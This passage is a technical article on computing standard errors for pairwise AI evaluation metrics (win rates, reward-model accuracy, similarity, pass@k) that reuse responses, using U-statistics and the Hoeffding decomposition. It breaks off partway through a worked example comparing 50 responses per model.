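# Standard errors for pairwise AI evaluations that reuse the same responses: U-statistics and the Hoeffding decomposition

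## What kind of average is a pairwise evaluation score?

Pairwise evaluation compares language models' outputs two at a time. An evaluator collects *responses*, each a single output from a model to one prompt, and judges which response in each pair is better or how similar the two are. The reported score is an average over many pairs. When each response appears in several pairs, the terms of that average depend on one another, so the usual error bar formula, which assumes independence, does not apply. Statisticians have studied such averages since the 1940s under the name *U-statistics*.

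The verdicts come from a *judge*, a person or language model that reads two responses and picks the better one. A *reward model* gives each response a numerical score, which an evaluator can use to compare two responses. Developers use reward models to train language models on human preferences and to pick the best of several responses (Liu, Yao and colleagues, *RM-Bench*, 2024), so they want to know how often a reward model scores a good response above a bad one.

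Any score from a finite set of responses would vary somewhat with fresh responses. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of the score over imagined repetitions of the whole evaluation. A *95% confidence interval* usually extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, and its *coverage* is the fraction of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value. Coverage is close to 95% when the standard error is correct and there is enough data. If the standard error is too small, coverage drops, and readers cannot tell this from the published table.

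### Kernels and U-statistics

A *kernel*, h(x, y), is a function that turns one pair of responses into one number, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Suppose model A has given m responses x₁, …, xₘ and model B has given n responses y₁, …, yₙ. Comparing every response of A with every response of B yields m × n kernel values. Their average is a *two-sample U-statistic*:

U = (1/mn) · Σᵢ Σⱼ h(xᵢ, yⱼ)

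With a single pool of n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the average over them is a *one-sample U-statistic*:

U = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ h(xᵢ, xⱼ), where the sum takes in each pair once

In a single pool the order of the two responses should not matter, so the kernel has to be symmetric, meaning h(x, y) = h(y, x). Anyone with an asymmetric kernel can always meet this requirement by averaging its values over both orders, as Ferguson points out in the lecture notes *U-Statistics* (2005). A familiar symmetric kernel for numbers is half the squared difference, (x − y)²/2, whose average over all pairs is the ordinary sample variance.

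*A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, published by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1948, introduced the general theory and the name U-statistic, in which the U stands for "unbiased". The *target*, θ, is the expected kernel value for a pair of randomly drawn responses. Every term in the average has expectation θ, and the expectation of an average is the average of the expectations whether or not the terms are independent. So U has expectation exactly θ at any sample size. Reusing responses therefore does not bias the score and affects only its standard error.

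An evaluator could avoid reuse by splitting the responses into separate pairs and judging each pair once. The terms would then be independent and the textbook error bar would be right, but the score would be less precise. Duchi shows in *U Statistics* (2021), a set of course slides, that for a single pool no weighted average of kernel values has a smaller expected squared error than the average over all pairs. The extra comparisons add information, though less than the same number of independent comparisons would.

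### Four common metrics

Several standard evaluation metrics fit this definition once the kernel is explicit.

| Metric | Responses in each pair | Kernel value | Target θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | x from model A, y from model B | 1 if the judge prefers x, ½ for a tie, 0 if the judge prefers y | Probability that a random response from A beats one from B, with ties as one half |
| Reward-model accuracy over all pairs | x preferred, y rejected | 1 if x has the higher reward, ½ if the rewards are equal, 0 otherwise | Area under the ROC curve |
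| Agreement with a gold ordering | both from one pool | 1 if the judge and the gold standard order the pair the same way, 0 if they differ | (τ + 1)/2, where τ is Kendall's tau |
| Mean similarity | both from one pool | Cosine similarity of the two responses | Expected similarity of two random responses |

Definitions of the *win rate* treat ties differently. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) counts a win for A only when a rater calls A's answer "somewhat better" or "much better", so ties get no credit, and it also reports a win difference between the two systems. Giving half credit for ties is convenient because A's and B's win rates then add up to one. If w is A's win rate with half credit, A's share of outright wins minus B's is 2w − 1, so the standard error of this difference is twice the standard error of w.

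For *reward-model accuracy*, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses the kernel in the table, which gives half credit for equal rewards. Liu and colleagues give credit only when the preferred response has a strictly higher reward. Averaging the half-credit kernel over all pairs of a preferred and a rejected response gives the Mann–Whitney statistic. *Concentration Inequalities for Two-Sample Rank Processes with Application to Bipartite Ranking* (2021) treats this statistic as a classic two-sample U-statistic and an unbiased estimator of the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve plots the share of preferred responses above each possible reward cutoff against the share of rejected responses above it.

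The area under the curve equals the average over all pairs for a simple geometric reason. As the cutoff falls, each of the n rejected responses it passes adds a strip of width 1/n under the curve. The strip's height is the share of preferred responses with a higher reward than that rejected response, so adding the strips averages over all pairs. Ties add a slanted segment to the curve, and the triangle under it supplies the half credit. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) likewise states that the area equals the probability that the positive example scores higher, plus half the probability of a tie.

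Many published accuracies for reward models are simpler than this, because benchmarks typically hold one preferred and one rejected response per prompt. No response appears twice, so the accuracy is a plain average over prompts. In most of *RewardBench 2* (2025), the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so chance is 25% instead of 50%. Liu and colleagues compare three preferred with three rejected responses for each prompt, in a 3 × 3 matrix. But the three on each side are a concise, a detailed and a formatted version of the same answer, so the theory for independent draws does not cover the nine comparisons. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) comes closer to the all-pairs case. It reports the AUC of reward models on responses with verified correctness. Language-model judges cannot easily rank 32 responses at once, so for them it samples five correct–incorrect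 pairs per prompt.

*Agreement with a gold ordering* applies when every response has a gold score, for instance from experts, instead of a label. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as its agreement with a ground-truth reward on the ranking of output pairs. Suppose the gold order of four responses is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the judge's order is 1, 3, 2, 4. They agree on five of the six pairs, so U = 5/6. If there are no ties, Kendall's tau is twice this fraction minus one, here 2/3. Tau runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for complete agreement. *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization* (2026) uses the complementary quantity, the probability that two orderings disagree on a random pair, which it calls ranking risk.

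*Mean similarity* measures how varied a model's output is. An embedding model converts each response into a long list of numbers, and the kernel is the cosine of the angle between two lists. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), each model generates 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts, which makes 1,225 pairs per model and prompt. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) uses ten responses per prompt, which makes 45 pairs, and reports one minus the cosine as a distance. Subtracting the cosine from one doesn't change the standard error. A two-sample average of the same kernel measures how alike two different models are.

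A standard error for mean similarity measures how precisely U estimates θ, not whether θ is worth estimating. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found cosine similarity to be only a modest predictor of whether two responses express the same idea. Responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas still had a median cosine of 0.703, compared with about 0.11 for responses to different prompts. Collecting more responses would shrink the standard error but would not make cosine similarity a better measure of whether responses share an idea.

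### Groups larger than two: pass@k

Kernels can take more than two responses. The metric *pass@k*, common in coding and mathematics evaluations, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Evaluators usually generate n attempts, with n larger than k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of groups of k that contain no correct attempt. With five attempts, two of them correct, and k = 2, three of the ten possible pairs contain no correct attempt, and the estimate is 0.7. Plugging the observed pass rate of 2/5 into the formula for independent attempts gives 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64, which on average is too low.

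Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, identify this estimator as a U-statistic whose kernel is the maximum of k correctness values, each 0 or 1. They then use Hoeffding's theory to find its variance on a fixed problem. Let ν be the probability that one attempt is correct. If a given attempt is correct, its group of k attempts always succeeds; if it is wrong, the group succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − ν)ᵏ⁻¹. The difference between these probabilities, (1 − ν)ᵏ⁻¹, is the influence of a single attempt on its group. From it they derive a variance of about k²ν(1 − ν)²ᵏ⁻¹/n when n, the number of attempts, is large. The formula divides by the number of attempts, not the number of groups, which is 1,820 for 16 attempts and k = 4.

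### The usual error bar

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is the usual reference for error bars in language-model evaluation. Confidence intervals were already common for Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models by human votes, but Miller found them "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer benchmarks, where developers tended to bold the highest score. The paper treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from a much larger population of questions. The standard error of the mean score is then s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of questions. If answers are scored right or wrong, this becomes √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers.

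Miller also warns against treating dependent observations as independent. Some benchmarks include several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On the reading benchmark DROP, the ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.44, while a formula that allows for dependence within a passage gave 1.34. To compare two models, Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) builds on the same kind of paired analysis.

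So far, each question has contributed one score or one difference to the average and has belonged to at most one group. But in an all-pairs table, the verdict on xᵢ and yⱼ belongs to two crossed groups, the verdicts that involve xᵢ and the verdicts that involve yⱼ.

### Nine comparisons from six responses

Three responses from each of two models are enough to see the difficulty. Suppose a judge compares all nine pairs and returns these verdicts, with 1 for a win by model A:

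| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **x₂** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **x₃** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The verdict on (x₁, y₁) shares x₁ with the two other verdicts in its row and y₁ with the two others in its column. Each of the nine verdicts likewise shares a response with four others and none with the remaining four, so 18 of the 36 pairs of verdicts share a response. A set in which no two verdicts share a response can have at most three members, such as (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and (x₃, y₃).

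Model A's win rate here is 5/9. All five wins involve the strong response x₁ or the weak response y₂. If model A had produced another response like x₂ instead of x₁, the top row would be 0, 1, 0 and the win rate would be 3/9. Replacing that one response changes the score by 2/9, whereas replacing one verdict in an average of nine independent verdicts can change it by at most 1/9.

Under the textbook central limit theorem, the mean of many independent draws, each with variance σ², is approximately normal with variance σ²/n. The nine verdicts are not independent because some of them share a response, and the same is true of a table of 2,500 verdicts from 50 responses per model. However, Hoeffding proved that U-statistics also approach a normal distribution as the number of *responses* grows, provided the squared kernel has a finite expectation. Outside some special cases, an evaluator can therefore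 keep the factor 1.96 in the confidence interval and has to replace only the standard error.

### Naming the target

The right standard error depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this question in February 2026 in AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities that are often both called "accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

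Whether a score estimates benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy changes its confidence interval, even when the score stays the same. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the document, compares methods on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The simple formula, standard deviation over √n, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population of questions.

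The choice matters at least as much for all-pairs averages. In *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size*, Huang (2026) studies averages over pairs of leaderboard entries, where comparing A with B and A with C uses A twice. Of the 8,911 pairs among 134 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering benchmark, 15.9% had scores within five percentage points of each other. This figure is exact and needs no error bar if it only describes those entries and their recorded results, but it has a standard error if it is used as an estimate for future entries. The number of pairs does not determine that standard error.

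A win rate allows the same readings. An evaluator with 50 stored responses from each of two models can ask how often the judge prefers A's stored texts to B's, and can answer by counting the verdicts on all 2,500 pairs. To estimate how often A would win with new responses to the same prompt, the evaluator treats the 100 responses as a random sample, and θ is the probability that a new response from A beats a new response from B. For a claim about new prompts, the evaluator treats the prompts as a random sample too, and several responses to one prompt are then not separate evidence about prompts. The table of verdicts can be identical in all three cases, so the evaluator has to say which one applies before computing an interval.

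### Hoeffding's decomposition and Hoeffding's inequality

*Hoeffding's inequality* is a different tool from the Hoeffding decomposition. It bounds the probability of large errors. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that their average misses its expectation by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). The bound holds at every sample size, but it gives wider margins than the normal approximation. With n = 100, a 95% guarantee takes a margin of 0.136, while the normal approximation for a proportion near one half gives 0.098. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the inequality in a proof about the share of responses that human raters mark correct. The inequality in this form requires independent values, so using the number of pairs as n repeats the ordinary error bar's mistake of treating pairs that share responses as independent.

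*Hoeffding's decomposition* is an exact identity for averages over pairs. Each verdict is the sum of θ, a part that depends only on A's response, a part that depends only on B's response, and a remainder specific to that pair. The variance of the average follows from the variances of these parts.

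## How does the Hoeffding decomposition split the variance?

The derivation starts with one verdict and then averages over the whole table. Let X be a random response from model A and Y a random response from model B, independent of X. From here on, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of responses from A and B, and m is reserved for the size of a group.

### One verdict in four parts

Four definitions do the splitting:

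θ = E[h(X, Y)]

a(x) = E[h(x, Y)] − θ

b(y) = E[h(X, y)] − θ

c(x, y) = h(x, y) − θ − a(x) − b(y)

Rearranging the last line gives h(x, y) = θ + a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y). The identity holds for any kernel with a finite expectation, because c is defined as what remains of h after subtracting the other three terms.

The functions a and b are the *first-order projections*. For a win rate, a(x) is the chance that response x beats a random response from B, minus A's overall win rate θ, so it is positive when x is a strong response. Similarly, b(y) is A's win rate against the fixed response y, minus θ, so it is positive when y is a weak response. The *interaction component* c(x, y) is the verdict on the pair minus θ + a(x) + b(y), the value expected from the two responses' average results. For example, a short answer that loses to most of B's responses but beats one particular long answer has a positive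 interaction with that answer.

For example, suppose the three responses per model in the previous section's table of nine verdicts are the only ones each model ever produces, all equally likely. Then θ is 5/9. Response x₁ wins all its comparisons, so a(x₁) = 1 − 5/9 = 4/9. In the table below, the cells show the interaction components and the margins show the projections.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | a(x) |
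|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 2/9 | −4/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| **x₂** | −1/9 | 2/9 | −1/9 | −2/9 |
| **x₃** | −1/9 | 2/9 | −1/9 | −2/9 |
| **b(y)** | −2/9 | 4/9 | −2/9 | |

The interaction largest in magnitude is at (x₁, y₂), where A's strongest response is compared with B's weakest. There, θ and the two projections sum to 13/9, but a verdict cannot exceed 1, so the interaction is −4/9. Interactions can therefore be large even when the judge has no odd preferences about particular pairings.

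### Why the parts are uncorrelated

Averaging a(X) over all of A's possible responses gives E[h(X, Y)] − θ, which is zero, and b(Y) averages to zero in the same way. The interaction component has a stronger property. It averages to zero for every fixed response, as each row and column of the small table shows. With x fixed,

E[c(x, Y)] = E[h(x, Y)] − θ − a(x) − E[b(Y)] = 0

because E[h(x, Y)] equals θ + a(x) by definition and E[b(Y)] is zero. Exchanging the two models gives E[c(X, y)] = 0 for every y.

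Since X and Y are independent, a(X) and b(Y) have covariance zero. When X is fixed at any value x, c(x, Y) averages to zero over Y, so a(x)·c(x, Y) does too. The product a(X)·c(X, Y) therefore averages to zero over all X and Y, and a(X) and c(X, Y) have covariance zero. The same argument with Y fixed shows that b(Y) and c(X, Y) have covariance zero.

Variances of uncorrelated quantities add. Write σ²₁₀ for the variance of a(X), σ²₀₁ for the variance of b(Y) and σ²₁₁ for the variance of a single comparison h(X, Y). Then

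σ²₁₁ = σ²₁₀ + σ²₀₁ + Var(c)

and the interaction variance is σ²₁₁ − σ²₁₀ − σ²₀₁. In the small table σ²₁₀ and σ²₀₁ are each 8/81 and σ²₁₁ is 20/81, which leaves 4/81 for the interaction. The responses account for 80% of the variance of a single verdict and the pairings for 20%.

Uncorrelated parts can still depend on one another; for example, x and y together determine c(x, y) exactly. The variance calculation uses only the zero covariances.

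### Averaging over the whole table

Each a(xᵢ) enters n₂ of the n₁n₂ verdicts, one for each opponent, so its total weight in the average is 1/n₁. Each b(yⱼ) has weight 1/n₂. The average over all pairs is therefore

U = θ + (1/n₁)·Σᵢ a(xᵢ) + (1/n₂)·Σⱼ b(yⱼ) + (1/n₁n₂)·Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The a(xᵢ) are independent of one another, so their average has variance σ²₁₀/n₁, and likewise the average of the b(yⱼ) has variance σ²₀₁/n₂. The interaction components are not independent, since c(x₁, y₁) and c(x₁, y₂) both involve x₁. They are uncorrelated, however. With x₁ fixed, the two components depend on separate responses from B and each averages to zero, so their product does too. The average of all n₁n₂ components thus has the same variance as an average of independent ones. Putting the pieces together gives

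**Var(U) = σ²₁₀/n₁ + σ²₀₁/n₂ + (σ²₁₁ − σ²₁₀ − σ²₀₁)/(n₁n₂)**

This formula is exact at every sample size. Only the variance of the interaction component is divided by the number of comparisons. The variance from happening to draw strong or weak responses is divided by the number of responses, so comparing the same responses more thoroughly doesn't reduce it.

If an evaluator draws three fresh responses per model from the small population above, the variance of the win rate is 8/243 + 8/243 + 4/729 = 52/729, so the standard error is 0.27. The interaction, which is the last term in the sum, accounts for 8% of that variance. With 50 responses per model, the standard error falls to 0.063 and the interaction's share falls to 0.5%.

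### The same result by counting

The variance of an average is the sum of the covariances between all ordered pairs of its terms, divided by the square of the number of terms. We can therefore derive Var(U) a second way by fixing one comparison, (xᵢ, yⱼ), and grouping all n₁n₂ comparisons, including that one, by which responses they share with it.

| Shared with (xᵢ, yⱼ) | Number of comparisons | Covariance |
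|---|---|---|
| Both responses | 1 | σ²₁₁ |
| Only xᵢ | n₂ − 1 | σ²₁₀ |
| Only yⱼ | n₁ − 1 | σ²₀₁ |
| Neither | (n₁ − 1)(n₂ − 1) | 0 |

Two verdicts that share xᵢ but have different opponents have covariance σ²₁₀, the variance of a(xᵢ). Once xᵢ is fixed, the two verdicts are independent and each has expectation θ + a(xᵢ), so they vary together only through a(xᵢ). Ferguson proves the corresponding lemma for groups of any size.

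Every comparison has the same counts, so

Var(U) = [σ²₁₁ + (n₂ − 1)σ²₁₀ + (n₁ − 1)σ²₀₁]/(n₁n₂)

Multiplying this out gives the formula from the decomposition. For the small table, the bracket is 20/81 + 2 × 8/81 + 2 × 8/81 = 52/81, and dividing by nine comparisons gives 52/729 again. Ferguson's general two-sample formula contains a misprint. Both of its sums should start at zero shared responses, but they start at one, which drops the σ²₁₀ and σ²₀₁ terms.

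### Two equally good models and an error-free judge

The components have simple values when each response's quality is a single number and the judge always picks the response with the higher quality. Suppose both models have the same continuous distribution of quality, with cumulative distribution function F, so that ties have probability zero and θ is 1/2.

A response of quality x beats a random opponent with probability F(x), so a(x) = F(x) − 1/2. For a continuous distribution, F(X) is uniform between 0 and 1 and so has variance 1/12. This gives σ²₁₀ = 1/12 and, by symmetry, σ²₀₁ = 1/12. Ferguson gets the same value from the covariance of two verdicts that share X. X beats two independent opponents with probability 1/3, because each of three responses from the same distribution is equally likely to be the best, so the covariance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. A single verdict is 0 or 1 with equal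 probability, so σ²₁₁ = 1/4. The interaction variance is therefore 1/4 − 1/12 − 1/12 = 1/12.

Thus one third of the variance of a single verdict comes from A's response, one third from B's and one third from the pairing, even though this judge makes no mistakes and favours no particular pairing. The interaction arises because a win counts as 1 regardless of its margin. When two responses are almost equal in quality, θ and the projections add up to about 1/2, but the verdict is either 0 or 1.

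Substituting these values gives

Var(U) = 1/(12n₁) + 1/(12n₂) + 1/(12n₁n₂) = (n₁ + n₂ + 1)/(12n₁n₂)

This is the classical variance of the Mann–Whitney statistic. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Mann-Whitney test* gives the variance of the number of wins as n₁n₂(n₁ + n₂ + 1)/12, and dividing by (n₁n₂)² gives the variance of the win rate. Before Hoeffding's theory existed, Mann and Whitney (1947), in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger...*, derived the variance from a recurrence relation for the probability of each possible number of wins. For 50 responses per model, the formula gives 101/30,000, so the standard error is 0.058. A 95% confidence interval extends about 11 percentage points on either side of the win rate, even if all 2,500 verdicts are correct.

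The value 1/12 is specific to models with equal quality distributions. Suppose A generates two drafts from the same distribution as B's single response and submits the better one. A's win rate is then 2/3, since the best of three drafts is A's two times out of three. If we measure quality by its percentile among single drafts, B's quality Y is uniform and A's quality X is the larger of two uniform variables. This gives a(x) = x − 2/3 and b(y) = 1/3 − y², so σ²₁₀ = 1/18 and σ²₀₁ = 4/45. With equal numbers of responses from both models, B's responses contribute 60% more variance than A's, so a few additional responses would reduce the variance more if they came from B.

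### One pool, and groups larger than two

When all n responses come from a single pool and the kernel is symmetric, the two projections are the same function a, with variance σ²₁. Write σ²₂ for the variance of a single comparison. The interaction variance is then σ²₂ − 2σ²₁. Each response enters n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so, as Huang notes for comparisons of leaderboard entries, its projection has weight 2/n in the average. The variance is

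**Var(U) = [2/(n(n − 1))] · [2(n − 2)σ²₁ + σ²₂]**

The bracket comes from counting the responses that pairs share. A given pair shares exactly one response with 2(n − 2) other pairs and both responses only with itself. With 50 responses, each of the 1,225 pairs shares exactly one response with 96 others. For large n, the variance is close to 4σ²₁/n, where the 4 is the square of the 2 in the weight.

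The formula can be checked on the sample variance, whose own variance is well known for normally distributed numbers. With the kernel (x − y)²/2 and numbers of variance v, σ²₁ is v²/2 and σ²₂ is 2v², so the formula gives the known value, 2v²/(n − 1). Ferguson works the same example for a general distribution but has a wrong sign in σ²₂. For normal numbers, that version would give 2v²/n, which is slightly too small.

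Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, also write the variance in another form. It replaces σ²₂ with σ²₁ plus the average variance among comparisons that involve one fixed response:

Var(U) = [(4n − 6)σ²₁ + 2w]/(n(n − 1)), where w is that average variance

The two forms agree by the law of total variance, which splits a comparison's variance into variation between responses and variation among the comparisons of a given response.

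For kernels that take m responses at a time, let σ²ₛ be the variance of the expected kernel value when s of the m responses are fixed. Two groups that share s responses have covariance σ²ₛ. To build a group that shares exactly s responses with a given one, choose s of its m members and then m − s of the n − m responses outside it. Hence

Var(U) = [1/C(n, m)] · Σ C(m, s)·C(n − m, m − s)·σ²ₛ, where s runs from 1 to m

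Setting m = 2 gives the formula for pairs. For large n the leading term is m²σ²₁/n. Walder and Karkhanis derive a variance of this form for pass@k, with m = k and σ²₁ = ν(1 − ν)²ᵏ⁻¹.

Rinaldo and Mesner (2016) show in *Lecture 25* that the exact variance lies between m²σ²₁/n and mσ²ₘ/n. The upper bound is the variance from splitting the responses into n/m separate groups and scoring each group once. For pairs, the bounds are 4σ²₁/n and 2σ²₂/n, so reusing responses can reduce the variance by a factor of at most σ²₂/(2σ²₁). When the interaction is small, σ²₂ is close to 2σ²₁, and judging all the pairs reduces the variance only slightly compared with judging separate pairs.

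A kernel that takes three responses at a time splits into a part for each response, a part for each of the three pairs and a part for the whole triple, all uncorrelated. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Hoeffding decomposition* states the general version and traces the terminology to Hoeffding's 1948 paper. Fisher and van Zwet's biographical memoir, *Wassily Hoeffding*, instead dates the decomposition to an unpublished 1961 paper, which covered arbitrary functions of n observations, not only averages of a kernel. The 1948 paper already had the first-order projections and the variance of U, which are enough for standard errors.

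### Why the first-order part dominates

Doubling the number of responses from both models halves the variance from the projections and cuts the variance from the interaction to a quarter. For larger groups, *Lecture 7* (Duchi, Han and Wu, 2019) shows that pairs of groups that share s responses contribute a term of order 1/nˢ to Var(U), so only the s = 1 term matters when n is large.

This is also the reason that U is approximately normal. Collect the first-order parts into

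Û = (1/n₁)·Σᵢ a(xᵢ) + (1/n₂)·Σⱼ b(yⱼ)

and call the average of the interaction components R, so that U − θ = Û + R. The proof takes four steps.

1. Û is the best approximation to U − θ among all sums of functions of single responses. For any other such sum S, the difference Û − S is uncorrelated with R, because R averages to zero whenever one response is fixed. The mean squared error of S is therefore E[R²] + E[(Û − S)²], which is smallest when S = Û.
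2. Û consists of two independent averages of independent terms. The ordinary central limit theorem applies to each of them, and a sum of independent normal variables is normal.
3. R vanishes faster than Û. Let N = n₁ + n₂. The variance of √N·R is Var(c)·(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), which tends to zero as both samples grow. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that √N·R exceeds any fixed margin tends to zero too.
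4. Slutsky's theorem says that adding a quantity that vanishes in this way does not change a limiting distribution. So √N·(U − θ) has the same normal limit as √N·Û.

If the share of responses from A tends to p, the limit has variance σ²₁₀/p + σ²₀₁/(1 − p). In *Lecture 8*, Duchi, Lu and Wu (2019) prove the one-sample theorem in nearly the same way, by showing that the ratio of Var(U) to Var(Û) tends to one. For two equally good models with 50 responses each, the standard deviation is 0.058 for Û and 0.0058 for R, a tenth as large.

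Statisticians call Û the *Hájek projection*, after Jaroslav Hájek. *Jaroslav Hajek and Asymptotic Theory of Rank Tests* (Jurečková, 1995) describes how Hájek proved the normality of a wide class of rank statistics in 1968 by projecting them onto sums of independent terms. Hájek and Václav Dupač then applied the results to the two-sample Wilcoxon statistic, which is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney count.

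Lehmann extended Hoeffding's theorem to two samples in *Consistency and Unbiasedness of Certain Nonparametric Tests* (1951, reprinted in 2012). For equal sample sizes n, the proof combines xᵢ and yᵢ into a single observation zᵢ, then applies Hoeffding's one-sample theorem to the zᵢ. The resulting average omits the comparisons of xᵢ with yᵢ, but these are only n of the n² comparisons, too few to affect the limit.

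A limit theorem does not establish how many responses are enough. For two identical continuous distributions, Mann and Whitney found the distribution of U "almost normal" with eight observations in each sample. That result assumes a known variance, but an evaluator usually has to estimate it. Huang calculated exact coverage for records that equal 1 with probability one fifth and 0 otherwise, using a kernel that equals 1 when two records match and 0 otherwise. Nominal 95% intervals that allowed for shared records covered the true value 92.8% of the time with 40 records and 94.0% with 160. The first-order part makes up 98% of the variance at 40 records, so the neglected interaction explains little of the shortfall. Errors in the estimated variance and the skewness of U are more likely causes.

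### What the theory assumes

The variance formulas assume that responses are independent within each model and between the two models. Generating each response in a separate call with the same prompt and settings normally ensures this. If one table mixes prompts, though, a hard prompt can lower the quality of both A's and B's responses to it, so a(xᵢ) and b(yⱼ) can be correlated.

The standard theorems also assume that the sample sizes do not depend on the results. Mukherjee (2026), in *Efficient response-adaptive randomization for multi-arm trials with prioritized composite endpoints*, studies clinical trials that violate this assumption by assigning more patients to the treatment that is ahead. The trial score is close to a win rate. It compares pairs of patients from two treatments and gives 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Mukherjee had to prove a sequential version of the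 projection argument to handle the changing sample sizes. The assumption also fails when an evaluator decides during the evaluation which model should generate more responses, based on the results so far.

The kernel must have finite variance, so its square must have a finite expectation. Every bounded kernel meets this condition, including verdicts of 0, ½ and 1 and cosine similarities. An unbounded kernel, such as a difference between two rewards, can violate it if extreme rewards are common enough.

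Hoeffding's theorem assumes a fixed kernel, a function h that does not change with n. An evaluator breaks this assumption by choosing the margin for a tie after looking at the scores, or by showing the judge examples from the same pool of responses. The verdict on one pair then depends on responses outside the pair. A judge that gives different verdicts on the same pair in repeated calls adds randomness that h(x, y) does not include.

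**Non-zero projection variance.** If σ²₁₀ and σ²₀₁ are both zero, Û is zero and only R remains. The variance then shrinks like 1/(n₁n₂), and the limit is generally not normal. Lehmann shows that this cannot happen to the Mann–Whitney statistic with continuous distributions unless one sample beats the other with probability one. This result assumes each response has a single quality number, so a judge with circular preferences can still produce zero projection variance at a win rate of one half.

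As the number of responses from both models grows, Lehmann keeps the ratio of n₁ to n₂ constant, and Ferguson lets it approach a limit. Wei and colleagues also allow the ratio to tend to zero or infinity, for a statistic that measures how far apart two distributions are, and show that the smaller sample then determines the rate of convergence. In the variance formula, with two equally good models and five responses from B, the term σ²₀₁/n₂ alone is 1/60, so the standard error stays above 0.129 even with thousands of responses from A.

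## How wrong is an error bar that treats pairs as independent?

The *naive standard error* treats every comparison as an independent observation. For a win rate from N comparisons, it is the standard deviation of a single verdict divided by √N. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) writes out the formula for verdicts with ties. If W comparisons are wins for model A, T are ties, and w is the win rate with half credit for ties, then

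naive standard error = √( [(W + T/4)/N − w²] / N )

The term in square brackets is the variance of a single verdict. With 40% wins, 20% ties and 40% losses, this variance is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for an even split of wins and losses without ties. The formula handles ties correctly, but dividing by N is right only if the comparisons are independent.

### The variance ratio

For a full table of n₁n₂ comparisons, the naive variance is σ²₁₁/(n₁n₂). Dividing the exact variance from the previous section by the naive variance gives

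**Var(U) / naive variance = 1 + (n₂ − 1)ρ_A + (n₁ − 1)ρ_B**

where ρ_A = σ²₁₀/σ²₁₁ and ρ_B = σ²₀₁/σ²₁₁. These are the *sharing correlations*. Two verdicts on the same response from A with different opponents have correlation ρ_A, and two verdicts on the same response from B have correlation ρ_B. Each comparison shares its A response with n₂ − 1 others and its B response with n₁ − 1 others, which explains the two multipliers. The true standard error is the naive one times the square root of the ratio.

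For a single pool of n responses, each pair shares one response with 2(n − 2) other pairs, and the ratio is

**1 + 2(n − 2)ρ, with ρ = σ²₁/σ²₂**

A sharing correlation is one variance divided by another, so it cannot be negative, and reusing responses never makes the naive standard error too large. The variance of a single comparison includes the variances of both projections, so ρ_A + ρ_B is at most 1, and the two-sample ratio of true to naive variance is at most the larger of n₁ and n₂. In a single pool, ρ is at most 1/2 and the ratio is at most n − 1. The naive standard error for the mean similarity of 50 responses can therefore be up to seven times too small. It is exactly seven times too small if there is no interaction, meaning that each response adds a fixed amount to the similarity of every pair it belongs to.

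The ratio resembles the *design effect* that *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates for benchmark questions grouped by subject. The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)·ICC, where m is the average group size and ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, is the correlation between two questions in the same group. Each pairwise comparison belongs to both a row and a column of the table, so the ratio has two terms of the form (m − 1)·ICC.

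Even a weak correlation can greatly increase the variance when the group is large. *Resolution Diagnostics* compared nine pairs of models adjacent in the ranking on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, which has about 859 questions per subject. The median correlation was 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88, and one pair had a design effect of 31.5. In a table with 1,000 responses per model, sharing correlations of 0.01 for both models make the true variance 21 times the naive one, so the naive standard error is less than a quarter of the true one.

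### Fifty responses against fifty

Suppose two equally good models each give 50 responses and an error-free judge compares all 2,500 pairs. From the previous section, the projection variances are both 1/12 and the verdict variance is 1/4, so both sharing correlations are 1/3.

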